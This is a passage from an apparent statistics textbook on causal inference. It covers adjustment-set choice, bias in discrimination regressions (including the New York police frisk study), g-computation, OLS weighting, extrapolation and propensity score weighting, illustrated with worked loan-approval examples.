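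The bureau is an instrumental variable, roughly one that affects the treatment and is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. If some confounding remains, adjusting for an instrument also makes the bias worse. Suppose savings raise both scores and loan amounts, the files omit savings, and the resulting bias is 0.05. Comparing applicants within the same bureau removes three quarters of the variation in scores but none of the part that comes from savings, so the bias becomes 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) reports that conditioning on an instrument always increases existing confounding bias in linear systems. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) extends the theory beyond linear models, under assumptions about the direction of the variables' effects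 on one another.

This is a problem for anyone who chooses covariates by their correlations. According to the 2012 paper, an instrument has every statistical sign of a confounder: it precedes the treatment, predicts the treatment, and predicts the outcome among people with the same treatment. The last association arises because the record is a collider, so among applicants with equal scores, those with the stricter bureau tend to have more savings. A propensity model that predicts the treatment very accurately may do so because it includes instruments, in which case any remaining confounding biases the estimate more.

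Still, the possibility that a plausible confounder is an instrument is a poor reason to drop it. If the lender also considers the bureau, omitting it adds another bias. In the example, when the two biases have the same sign, adjusting for the bureau gives less bias once the bias from omitting it exceeds 0.15.

### Efficient adjustment sets

Several sets of covariates are often valid. Henckel and colleagues work through an abstract graph of six variables that fits a loan decision well. In the loan example, education affects both the applicant's job and her credit record. The lender calculates a score from her job, existing debt and record, then makes a decision from the score and the record. The only back-door path from record to decision is record ← education → job → score → decision. Adjusting for education, job or both blocks this path, and adjusting for debt is optional, so there are six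 valid sets.

Many analysts adjust for the direct causes of the treatment, here education, because these always satisfy the back-door criterion when the files contain them. Henckel and colleagues show that this choice is usually inefficient, since direct causes tend to correlate strongly with the treatment. Adjusting for as few covariates as possible is also generally a poor rule, because it leaves out predictors of the outcome.

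Adjusting for their optimal set gives the estimate with the lowest large-sample variance of any valid set. The set is built from the variables on the causal paths from treatment to outcome, leaving out the treatment itself. In the loan graph these are the score and the decision, and their direct causes are job, debt, record and score. The optimal set consists of these direct causes, excluding the treatment, the variables on the causal paths and everything those variables affect, which leaves job and debt.

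Witte, Henckel and Maathuis (2020), in *On Efficient Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, found a simpler description of the optimal set. If we remove the score from the graph and redirect its incoming arrows to the decision, the optimal set is every variable with an arrow into the decision, except the treatment.

Henckel and colleagues can always find a best valid set from the graph alone, without knowing the strengths of the arrows or assuming normally distributed errors. This is surprising because the graph alone is not enough to rank every pair of valid sets. They also give a pruning procedure that starts from any valid set and removes covariates without ever raising the large-sample variance. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (Rotnitzky and Smucler, 2019) extended the theory from linear regression to a broad class of non-parametric estimators, which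 do not assume a particular form for the relation between covariates and outcome. An optimal set still exists in this broader setting for any single treatment.

However, whether adjusting for a variable helps depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for. Adding education removes the confounding if she has adjusted for nothing else, but if she has already adjusted for job, it only uses up variation in the record and raises the variance of the estimate.

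The optimality result also applies to large samples and valid sets, and in a small sample a slightly invalid set can do better. In the two-bureau example, suppose there is no other confounding and the bureau has a weak influence on the lender, so that leaving it out causes a bias of 0.017. With 1,000 applicants, the RMSE is 0.036 without the bureau and 0.063 with it. The two are equal at about 10,000 applicants, and beyond that the valid set, which includes the bureau, has the lower RMSE. *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models* (2025) addresses this problem by considering all possible adjustment sets instead of only the valid ones. But analysts rarely know that a bias is this small, so starting from a valid set is safer in practice.

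### Omitted and included variables in discrimination studies

The back-door criterion is meant for analysts who want to estimate a causal effect. Researchers who study discrimination often want to know instead whether a group fares worse for no good reason. These two questions correspond to the two main doctrines of US discrimination law: disparate treatment, which concerns a decision maker's discriminatory purpose, and disparate impact, which concerns a policy's unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the policy's purpose.

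The usual statistical test for either is a regression of the decision on race or sex and a list of controls, but the list can omit variables that should be controlled for or include some that should not.

Omitted-variable bias arises when the regression omits a factor that affects the decision and differs between groups. Suppose a lender sees payment histories that the analyst does not have, a good history raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and good histories are 20 percentage points more common among white applicants. The regression will show a gap of 6 percentage points in favor of white applicants even if the lender ignores race.

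Included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, arises when a regression controls for a factor through which the disparity arises. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1955 the power company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement unlawful, without needing to find a discriminatory motive. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have missed the harm from the requirement, because it would have compared Black and white employees who both had a diploma or both lacked one.

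Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, work this out in a small model. Let E be an employee's experience, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to race. Let H = 1 if the employee has a diploma, and let the chance of promotion be E × H. Half the employees are Black, half have diplomas, and the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is ρ. Given experience and diploma, the racial gap in promotions is 0. Given experience alone, it is

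E × (1 + ρ)/2 − E × (1 − ρ)/2 = E × ρ

and since E averages one half, the average gap is ρ/2. If 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4, and Black employees' promotion rate is 20 percentage points lower.

Both gaps are correct, since 0 reflects that the company applied its rule to everyone alike and −0.20 reflects the rule's result. The model does not specify whether race causes the difference in diplomas, so −0.20 need not be a causal effect of race. Choosing between the two numbers requires judging whether a diploma is a proper ground for promotion, which cannot be determined from the graph.

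Many covariates are harder to classify than the diploma. In a segregated city, a zip code may be a proxy for race and may also contain information about risk. Ayres proposed including such variables but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, object that specific caps are hard to choose and defend. They propose letting the decision maker's objective determine how much each covariate counts.

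### Risk-adjusted regression and the New York police stops

Their method, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of controls with a single number. Police frisks show how it works. US officers may pat down a person they have stopped if they believe that the person has a weapon. Let Y = 1 if an officer frisks the person, and let W(1) = 1 if a frisk would find a weapon. The analyst proceeds in three steps:

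1. Estimate each person's risk, μ = P(W(1) = 1 | X, S), from everything known before the frisk, including race.
2. Regress the frisk decision on race and risk alone.
3. Check how far an unrecorded factor could change the answer, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

Furtive movements or a zip code then count only as far as they predict weapons. With S = 1 for the minority group and S = 0 for white people, the estimand is

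∫ { logit P(Y = 1 | S = 1, μ) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = 0, μ) } f(μ) dμ

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and f is the distribution of risk in the population. In words, it is the difference in the log-odds of a frisk between people of equal risk, averaged over all levels of risk. Exponentiating it gives an odds ratio.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers trained the risk model on the frisks among about one million stops in 2008 and 2009, then used it to predict risk for the 1.2 million stops in 2010 and 2011.

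| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded covariates except hair and eye color | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk widens the raw disparity because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. Adjusting for all the covariates narrows the disparity because they include items such as "furtive movements", which predict weapons poorly but which officers recorded at different rates by race.

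An earlier analysis, RAND's *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, matched white and nonwhite pedestrians on more than 25 features of the stop. It, too, found racial differences considerably smaller than the raw ones. RAND compared people in similar circumstances, whereas Jung and colleagues compared people of similar risk, so their results can differ even if both are calculated correctly.

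The risk-adjusted ratio measures unjustified disparity, not a causal effect of race, as Jung and colleagues stress. They simulated 10 million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances and not on race itself. The true risk-adjusted odds ratios were still 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these ratios almost exactly, while the regression with every control estimated similar frisk rates for all three groups. A ratio of 2.0 in the real data could therefore arise even if officers would have acted the same way had they perceived the person's race differently.

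The ratio of 1.2 is more relevant to that causal question, but it adjusts for officers' own judgments, recorded after the stop, of whether a movement looked furtive. If perceived race affects those judgments, controlling for them removes part of the effect.

Risk adjustment also requires a decision with a measurable objective. Frisks suit it unusually well because their legal purpose is to protect officers from weapons, and the form records whether a frisk found one. Lending is also a reasonable candidate if repayment is the only goal. Where a decision has several goals, as university admission does, there may be no single risk to adjust for. Even with frisks, someone could argue that searching low-risk people deters crime in some neighborhoods. Jung and colleagues allowed for this by also adjusting for police precinct and type of location. This did not change the disparity for Black people,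 though it may have reintroduced included-variable bias.

Estimating risk also requires an ignorability assumption, because nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they did not frisk. If officers reacted to nervous answers that the form omits, the people they frisked were riskier than their records suggest, and a model trained on those records overstates the risk of people they did not frisk.

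Averaging over risk can also hide a reversal. Among low-risk people, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk people they frisked Black people more often. Which group they frisked more on average therefore depends on how much weight each level of risk gets. Officers frisked both groups more often than white people at every level of risk, so this problem does not affect the main finding.

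The odds ratios come from the 2019 version of the study. The latest version, retitled *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, measures disparities in percentage points and again finds that officers frisked Black and Hispanic people substantially more often than white people of comparable risk. In the supplement, Jung and colleagues also divided the city's 76 precincts into three groups by the racial composition of stops and found similar disparities in each. These estimates are less secure, because in the precincts with the fewest stops of white people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risks could reverse the sign of the disparity.

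Showing that a disparity lacks justification is one part of the legal test for disparate impact. Even a justified policy can be unlawful if a feasible alternative would have a smaller adverse effect on the minority group. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel used the same 2.2 million stops to look for such alternatives, and proposed frisk policies that would be just as efficient but produce smaller disparities.

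All of these comparisons include only people whom the police stopped and recorded, so no choice of covariates removes the selection problem that Knox and colleagues raised. In later New York data, racial differences in frisk rates shrank over time and were no longer statistically significant after a court ordered reforms, according to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023). But when the analysis allowed for stops that officers had failed to document, Black people were more likely to be frisked between 2016 and 2019, by about 8 to 14 percentage points.

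## Outcome regression

Once the analyst has chosen the covariates, the most direct way to estimate the effect is to model the decision itself. Outcome regression, also known as g-computation or standardization, has five steps:

1. Fit a model for the mean of Y given A and X.
2. Predict every person's outcome with A set to 1, whatever their actual treatment.
3. Predict every person's outcome again with A set to 0.
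4. Average each set of predictions over the whole sample and subtract.
5. Bootstrap the standard error. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeat steps 1 to 4. After 1,000 or so rounds, the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error.

If μ̂₁(X) and μ̂₀(X) are the model's predictions under the two treatment values, the estimate is

ATE estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ { μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) }

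When the model is the four approval rates in the loan data, the two averages are again 0.72 and 0.50. The standard error of their difference is about 0.033, so the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about 0.155 to 0.285. To estimate the ATT, the analyst averages the same predictions over only the 680 applicants with clean records.

The bootstrap measures sampling variability but not bias from a wrong model, as Smith, Mansournia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code*. If the model in step 1 is wrong, the bootstrap gives an interval around a biased estimate.

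### Deriving the g-formula

Steps 2 to 4 estimate a quantity called the g-formula. The derivation in Ye and Zhao (2026), *g-computation, IPW and AIPW*, takes three lines:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x] × P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] × P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] × P(X = x)

The first line is the law of total expectation, by which the population mean is the average of the subgroup means, weighted by subgroup size. It requires no causal assumptions. The second line follows from ignorability and overlap, and the third from consistency, as in the loan example.

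The plain average among people with treatment a looks almost the same:

E[Y | A = a] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] × P(X = x | A = a)

Only the last factor differs. The approval rates of 0.80 and 0.60 average to 0.72 when weighted by the job mix of all applicants, and to 0.741, the raw rate, when weighted by the job mix of applicants with clean records.

The statistician James Robins originally proposed g-computation for settings where treatment is repeated over time and earlier treatment affects later confounders. *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology* explains that g-computation is equivalent to standardization when there is a single treatment.

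### What the coefficient estimates

Many analysts skip steps 2 to 4. They fit the additive regression

Y = β₀ + τA + βX + error

by ordinary least squares and report τ as the effect. In the loan data τ is 0.253, although the ATE is 0.22 and X is the only confounder.

This model allows only one effect, but the record changes the approval rate by 0.10 for applicants with steady jobs and by 0.40 for the others. The least-squares estimate falls between the two and fits neither group well. For applicants with a steady job and a blemished record, the model predicts an approval rate of 0.58, but the actual rate is 0.70. Using this model in steps 2 to 4 would not help, because its two predictions differ by 0.253 for every applicant.

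The economist Joshua Angrist worked out the terms of the compromise in 1998. If the regression has a separate indicator for each subgroup x, then

τ = Σₓ nₓeₓ(1 − eₓ)Δₓ / Σₓ nₓeₓ(1 − eₓ)

where nₓ is the subgroup's size, eₓ is the share who have the treatment, and Δₓ is the gap in outcomes. Applicants with steady jobs get a weight of 600 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 96 and the others get 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100, so

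τ = (96 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.40) / 196 = 0.253

These weights favor subgroups where the treatment is close to evenly split, because estimates of the gap are more precise there. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the variance of a subgroup's estimated gap is proportional to 1 / {nₓeₓ(1 − eₓ)}, and weighting each gap by the inverse of its variance gives the most precise pooled estimate. This is ideal when the effect is the same for everyone. Otherwise, it gives a precise estimate of an average whose weights the analyst did not choose.

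Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, rewrites the coefficient as a mixture of the ATT and the ATU, the effect on people who do not have the treatment:

τ = w₁ × ATT + (1 − w₁) × ATU

w₁ = (1 − ρ)V₀ / {ρV₁ + (1 − ρ)V₀}

Here ρ is the share of people with the treatment, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the propensity score among people with and without it. The causal interpretation requires ignorability and some linearity assumptions. If the variances are equal, w₁ is 1 − ρ, which is backwards because the larger a group is, the less the effect on its members counts. In the loan data, 68% of applicants have clean records, but the effect on them gets only 35% of the weight, so the coefficient is closer to the ATU (0.288) than to the ATT (0.188).

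Whether this matters depends on the share treated and on which effect the analyst wants. Słoczyński reanalyzed data on a job training program in which 1.1% of 16,177 people took part. The coefficient was $794 a year. A model with interactions gave an ATT of $796 and an ATE of −$4,930, so the coefficient is close to that model's ATT but has the opposite sign from its ATE. In a study of cash transfers to poor mothers, 87.5% of the sample received them, but the effect on recipients got only 13% to 22% of the weight. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports that when 13% of job postings are for remote jobs, the effect of remote work on those postings' pay gets 81% of the weight.

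The additive coefficient and the g-formula sometimes give nearly the same estimate. Smith and colleagues used data on 5,735 intensive care patients, of whom 38% had a catheter placed in the heart. Adjusting for sex alone, they estimated an increase in 30-day deaths of 7.35 percentage points with the additive coefficient and 7.37 with the g-formula.

A regression coefficient is also a difference between two weighted averages of individual outcomes. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, 2021) derives the weight on each person. After weighting, the two treatment groups have identical covariate means, much as they would in an experiment, but in the additive regression these means generally differ from those of the full sample. In the loan regression, 49% of each weighted group have steady jobs, compared with 60% of the actual applicants.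 The weights depend only on treatment and covariates, so an analyst can inspect them before seeing any decisions, for instance with the R package described in *lmw* (2023).

One defense of the coefficient is that it describes a definite population. According to *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (2026), the coefficient equals the overlap-weighted effect when the propensity score is linear in the covariates. This is the effect among people who could plausibly have had either treatment value. An analyst may well want to estimate this effect, but should choose it deliberately.

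The defense is weaker for treatments with several levels, such as five credit grades. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) shows that the coefficient on each level generally includes some of the effects of the other levels. The coefficient for grade B could change because grade C has a larger effect on some applicants than on others.

### One model or two

The simplest repair is to let the effect vary with the covariates. Adding the product of record and job to the loan regression gives

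Y = 0.20 + 0.40T + 0.50X − 0.30TX

This model is saturated, meaning it has as many parameters as subgroup means, so it reproduces all four approval rates. The coefficient on T is now 0.40, which is the effect for applicants without steady jobs. To make the coefficient equal the ATE, the analyst can subtract the mean of X, 0.6, from X before fitting. The coefficient then becomes 0.40 − 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.22. Predicting and averaging gives the same answer without centering.

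Another option is to fit one regression to people who received the treatment and another to people who did not, then use both to predict outcomes for everyone. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, prove that under ordinary least squares, these separate linear regressions give the same estimates as a single regression with all treatment-covariate interactions. They attribute the odd weights to a misspecified model and recommend fixing the model instead of diagnosing the weights. This seems right in most applications.

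Fitting a separate regression in each group adds one parameter per covariate. This reduces precision only slightly when people greatly outnumber covariates; in one of Hazlett and Shinkre's simulations, the spread of the estimates grew by about 5%. With 40 people in the smaller group and 30 covariates, a separate regression for that group would be very unstable. A pooled model is then more practical because it estimates the covariates' coefficients from both groups at once, though it assumes that the coefficients are the same in both.

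### Logistic models and odds ratios

Approval is a yes-or-no outcome, and a linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Many analysts therefore use logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds. Its treatment coefficient is a log odds ratio, not an average effect on the probability of approval. An odds ratio of 4 raises an approval rate of 0.50 to 0.80, but a rate of 0.90 only to 0.97.

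The odds ratio for a whole population does not have to be an average of the odds ratios within its subgroups. Suppose half the applicants are homeowners, and homeowners and renters are equally likely to have clean records, so there is no confounding. A clean record raises approval from 0.50 to 0.80 for homeowners and from 0.20 to 0.50 for renters, so the odds ratio is 4 in both groups. Over everyone, approval rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and the odds ratio is 3.4. Because of this property, called non-collapsibility, Smith and colleagues warn against using the coefficient from an adjusted logistic regression as a population effect. The difference in probabilities does not have this problem, and in this example it is 0.30 both within each group and overall.

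Logistic regression works well as the model in step 1 because its predictions are probabilities, which the analyst can average as usual. It still needs the right terms. Without an interaction, a logistic regression on the original loan data gives an odds ratio of 3.24, and averaging its predictions gives an effect of 0.248. With the interaction, the estimated effect is 0.22.

### Flexible learners and regularization bias

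With dozens of covariates, an analyst can't list every interaction and nonlinear relationship that might matter. Machine learning methods such as the lasso, random forests and boosting search for them automatically. To avoid fitting noise, these methods regularize: they shrink or smooth their predictions, which adds some bias but lowers variance. Analysts normally tune the amount of regularization to predict decisions well, but the best setting for prediction can be a poor one for estimating an effect.

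Suppose the analyst fits separate models to the loan applicants with and without clean records. The true difference between applicants with and without steady jobs is 0.20 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, but a penalty halves the fitted differences to 0.10 and 0.25. Each model still predicts its own group's average correctly. Over all 1,000 applicants, the two models' predictions average 0.731 and 0.444, so the estimated effect is 0.287, halfway between 0.22 and the raw gap of 0.354. The penalty has removed half of the adjustment for jobs and so restored half of the confounding, an error called regularization bias.

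In a single model for both groups, the penalty can also shrink the estimated effect of the treatment. A decision tree that never splits on the treatment, here the credit record, estimates an effect of exactly zero.

Larger samples need less shrinkage, so the bias falls toward zero, but it can fall more slowly than the standard error. Grigoryan (2026) states in *Regression adjustment and weighting* that the errors of these learners shrink like n^(−α), with α between 1/4 and 1/2 if the true relation is smooth enough. If α = 0.3 and the bias in the effect estimate shrinks at that rate, going from 1,000 applicants to 100,000 divides the bias by about 4 and the standard error by 10, so the confidence interval is more likely to miss the true effect in the larger sample. Grigoryan treats any rate faster than n^(−1/4) as sufficient for ordinary confidence intervals with g-computation, but in general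 that threshold applies only after a doubly robust correction, which also requires a model of the treatment.

Flexible learners also need a lot of data. *Discussion*, the last chapter of an online textbook on these methods, notes that simpler parametric models may do better in small samples.

### Silent extrapolation

A regression model can make a prediction for anyone, including people unlike anybody in the data. In Ye and Zhao's example of 20 hospital patients, seven had severe injuries, and only one of those seven did not have surgery. That patient died, so the g-formula predicts that all seven would have died without surgery, and it estimates that surgery lowers the death rate by 0.37. If that patient had lived, the estimate would have been 0.02. A table of counts makes it obvious that the estimate depends on one patient. When a cell is empty, the table provides no estimate for that group,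 but a regression still produces one, and nothing in its output marks it as a guess.

Another hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 in each of five income bands. Half the applicants in bands 1 to 3 and all of those in bands 4 and 5 have clean records. The analyst fits separate models to applicants with and without clean records. For those without, the analyst tries both a straight line in income and a quadratic curve.

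| Income band | Approval rate, clean record | Approval rate, record not clean | Straight-line prediction, not clean | Quadratic prediction, not clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | no applicants | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.90 | no applicants | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.70 | | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The straight line gives an ATE of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.28. Suppose that this lender treats applicants with blemished records the same in income bands 4 and 5 as in band 3, so that it would approve 44% of them in those bands. The true effect is then 0.33, well outside the interval. An analyst could easily keep the straight line, because it is within 0.02 of every observed rate and a test for curvature has a p-value of about 0.10.

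The quadratic model's estimate of 0.32 is much closer, but mostly because the curve happens to flatten at about the right income. The model also implies that approval falls from band 4 to band 5. Its interval, from 0.23 to 0.41, is three times as wide, which at least reflects some of the uncertainty about the empty cells.

An analyst can check for the problem in two ways. The first is to compare the covariate ranges of the treatment groups. In this example, the incomes of applicants without a clean record stop at band 3. With many covariates, each range may match even though some combinations of values are missing, so the analyst has to check combinations too. The second is to change the functional form and see whether the estimate changes. A logistic curve for the applicants without clean records gives 0.24, compared with 0.25 from the line and 0.32 from the quadratic. Agreement between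 two forms does not prove that the estimate is right, since the line and the logistic curve give similar answers here and both are wrong.

Negative implied weights are another sign of extrapolation. In the straight-line model, the applicants in band 1 without clean records have a total weight of −1/6 in the predicted average for people without clean records, so approving more of them would flatten the line and lower that average. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta also found negative weights in the data on the training program, where an additive regression gave a large negative weight to a nonparticipant who had earned more than $150,000 in 1975. However, Hazlett and Shinkre caution that positive weights do not guarantee that comparable people exist in both groups.

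More data of the same kind would leave bands 4 and 5 empty, so the analyst has to justify the chosen curve using knowledge of the lender or ask a narrower question. For applicants in bands 1 to 3, the straight line and the quadratic both give an effect of 0.27. This is also the effect on everyone without a clean record, since all of them are in those bands.

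## Propensity score weighting

Unlike outcome regression, propensity score weighting does not use the lender's decisions until step 4:

1. Model e(X), the probability of treatment given the covariates, usually with a logistic regression of A on X.
2. Give each treated person a weight of 1/e(X) and each untreated person a weight of 1/{1 − e(X)}.
3. Check that the weighted groups have similar covariates. If they don't, revise the model and return to step 2.
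4. Calculate the weighted mean outcome in each group and subtract.
5. Bootstrap the standard error, refitting the score model in every resample so that the result allows for the estimated weights.

In the loan data, e(X) is 480/600 = 0.8 for applicants with steady jobs and 200/400 = 0.5 for the rest.

| Applicants | Number | Approvals | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
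| Steady job, clean record | 480 | 384 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 600 | 480 |
| No steady job, clean record | 200 | 120 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 400 | 240 |
| Steady job, record not clean | 120 | 84 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 600 | 420 |
| No steady job, record not clean | 200 | 40 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 400 | 80 |

The weighted approval rate is 720/1,000 = 0.72 with a clean record and 500/1,000 = 0.50 without one, so the estimate is again 0.22.

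### Why weighting works

Ye and Zhao prove that weighting recovers the mean of Y(1) as follows:

E[AY / e(X)] = E[A Y(1) / e(X)]

= E[ E{A Y(1) | X} / e(X) ]

= E[ E{A | X} × E{Y(1) | X} / e(X) ]

= E[ E{Y(1) | X} ] = E[Y(1)]

The first line follows from consistency, because the outcome counts only when A = 1, and then Y = Y(1). The second line averages within each covariate profile, then over profiles. In the third line, the inner mean splits into two factors by ignorability. The first factor, E{A | X}, equals e(X), so it cancels with the denominator. Overlap ensures that e(X) is never zero. The proof for Y(0) is the same, with 1 − A and 1 − e(X) in place of A and e(X).

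*Chapter 11 Propensity scores*, from a set of lecture notes, reaches the same result from the back-door adjustment formula by multiplying and dividing by P(A = a | X = x):

Σₓ P(x) × P(y | a, x) = Σₓ P(x, a, y) / P(a | x)

With unlimited data, weighting and outcome regression give the same answer. They can differ in a sample because each relies on a different fitted model.

The weights depend on the covariates only through the score. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed why one number is enough. Their balancing theorem is

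X ⊥ A | e(X)

Among people with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in both treatment groups. Suppose the treatment is a clean record, and 100 renters with steady jobs and 300 homeowners without steady jobs each have a 0.6 chance of having one. On average, 60 renters and 180 homeowners will have a clean record, and 40 renters and 120 homeowners will not. Renters make up a quarter of each group, so the two groups have the same mix of housing and job status.

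A second theorem carries ignorability over from the covariates to the score. If treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given X, then

P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)) = E[ e(X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X) ] = e(X)

so it is also independent of them given e(X). Rosenbaum and Rubin call any function of the covariates that balances them a balancing score, and the propensity score is the coarsest one. Finer scores work too. An analyst who wants separate estimates for men and women can group people by both score and sex, and the other covariates will still balance.

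The balancing theorem holds for the true propensity score, but an estimated score from a badly chosen model may not balance the covariates. The theorem also applies only to covariates included in the score, not to omitted ones such as savings.

### Dividing by the right total

The proof suggests dividing each weighted sum by n, the size of the whole sample. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which comes from survey sampling:

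(1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ/êᵢ − (1/n) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − êᵢ)

The Hájek, or normalized, estimator divides by the sum of the weights in each group:

{Σ AᵢYᵢ/êᵢ} / {Σ Aᵢ/êᵢ} − {Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − êᵢ)} / {Σ (1 − Aᵢ)/(1 − êᵢ)}

In the loan data the weights in each group add up to exactly 1,000, so the two estimators agree.

A common mistake is to divide by the number of people actually in each group. This gives "approval rates" of 720/680 = 1.06 and 500/320 = 1.56, and an effect of −0.50. Rates above 1 are obviously wrong, but with a rarer outcome the same mistake could produce plausible numbers. The mistake is easy to make because group sizes are the right divisors for stabilized weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the share of the sample with that treatment value. For the loan data, these shares are 0.68 and 0.32, and the stabilized weights add up to 680 and 320.

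The two correct estimators differ when the score model is slightly off. Suppose the analyst's model gives applicants with steady jobs a score of 0.75 instead of 0.8. The weights now add up to 1,040 in the clean-record group and 880 in the other. Horvitz–Thompson gives 0.752 − 0.416 = 0.336, and Hájek gives 0.723 − 0.473 = 0.250, which is much closer to 0.22. The size of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Every application is either approved or refused, so a clean record should lower refusals by as much as it raises approvals. But if the analyst codes refusals as 1 and approvals as 0, Horvitz–Thompson estimates that a clean record lowers refusals by 0.176, while Hájek still estimates a change of 0.250.

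The normalized (Hájek) estimator is a better default than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The gap between their estimates can be larger in real data. Ye and Zhao estimate the effect of school meal programs on children's body mass index, which was 0.53 points higher among participants before adjustment. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is −1.52 (standard error 0.49), and the Hájek estimate is −0.16 (standard error 0.25).

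### Weights for other populations

The same method can estimate the effect in other populations. Let h(X) measure how much each covariate profile should count. The analyst then weights treated people by h(X)/e(X) and untreated people by h(X)/{1 − e(X)}, and uses the normalized estimator.

| Population | h(X) | Weight if treated | Weight if untreated | Loan estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (ATE) | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 0.220 |
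| The treated (ATT) | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) | 0.188 |
| The untreated | 1 − e | (1 − e)/e | 1 | 0.288 |
| Overlap population | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | 0.253 |

To estimate the ATT, treated people get a weight of 1 and untreated people get a weight equal to their odds of treatment. Ridgeway (2025), in *L9 Boosted propensity score estimation*, derives this by counting. If 48 treated people and 3 untreated people share a covariate profile, each of the 3 has to count 48/3 = 16 times for the groups to match, and 16 is the odds of treatment for that profile.

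In the overlap population, people with propensity scores near 0.5 get the most weight, because e(1 − e) is largest there. The overlap estimate is 0.253, the same as the additive regression coefficient, because both methods weight the two job groups in the same way.

### Checking balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, calculated for each covariate:

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √{(s₁² + s₀²)/2}

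where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the covariate's means in the two treatment groups, and s₁² and s₀² are its variances. After weighting, the analyst recalculates the means but normally keeps the original variances, so that the scale stays the same. Before weighting, 71% of loan applicants with clean records have steady jobs, compared with 37.5% of the others, and the SMD is 0.70. After weighting, both shares are 60% and the SMD is 0.

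By a common rule of thumb, absolute SMDs below 0.1 are acceptable. The bias from an imbalance also depends on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. In the loan data, an SMD of 0.1 would be a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share of people with steady jobs, enough to bias the estimated effect by 1 to 2 percentage points. The same SMD might cause no bias for a covariate that the lender ignores.

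Two groups can have the same covariate means but different distributions. For example, their average incomes may be equal even though one group contains only middle incomes and the other only high and low ones. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) adapts three tests that compare whole distributions to weighted data. Analysts can also compare the means of squares and products of covariates.

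Treatment groups that are balanced overall can still be imbalanced within subgroups. *Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata* (Mackay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sleeping pills and falls among elderly hospital patients. Patients admitted for diabetes and for fractures differ in their risk of falling, their chance of getting the pills and how age affects both. Mackay and colleagues fit a separate propensity score model in each subgroup, then rescale the weights so that both treatment groups have the same mix of subgroups as the original data. A lender might need the same approach for mortgage and car loan applicants.

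### Effective sample size and score histograms

Weighting costs precision when a few people carry much of the weight. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

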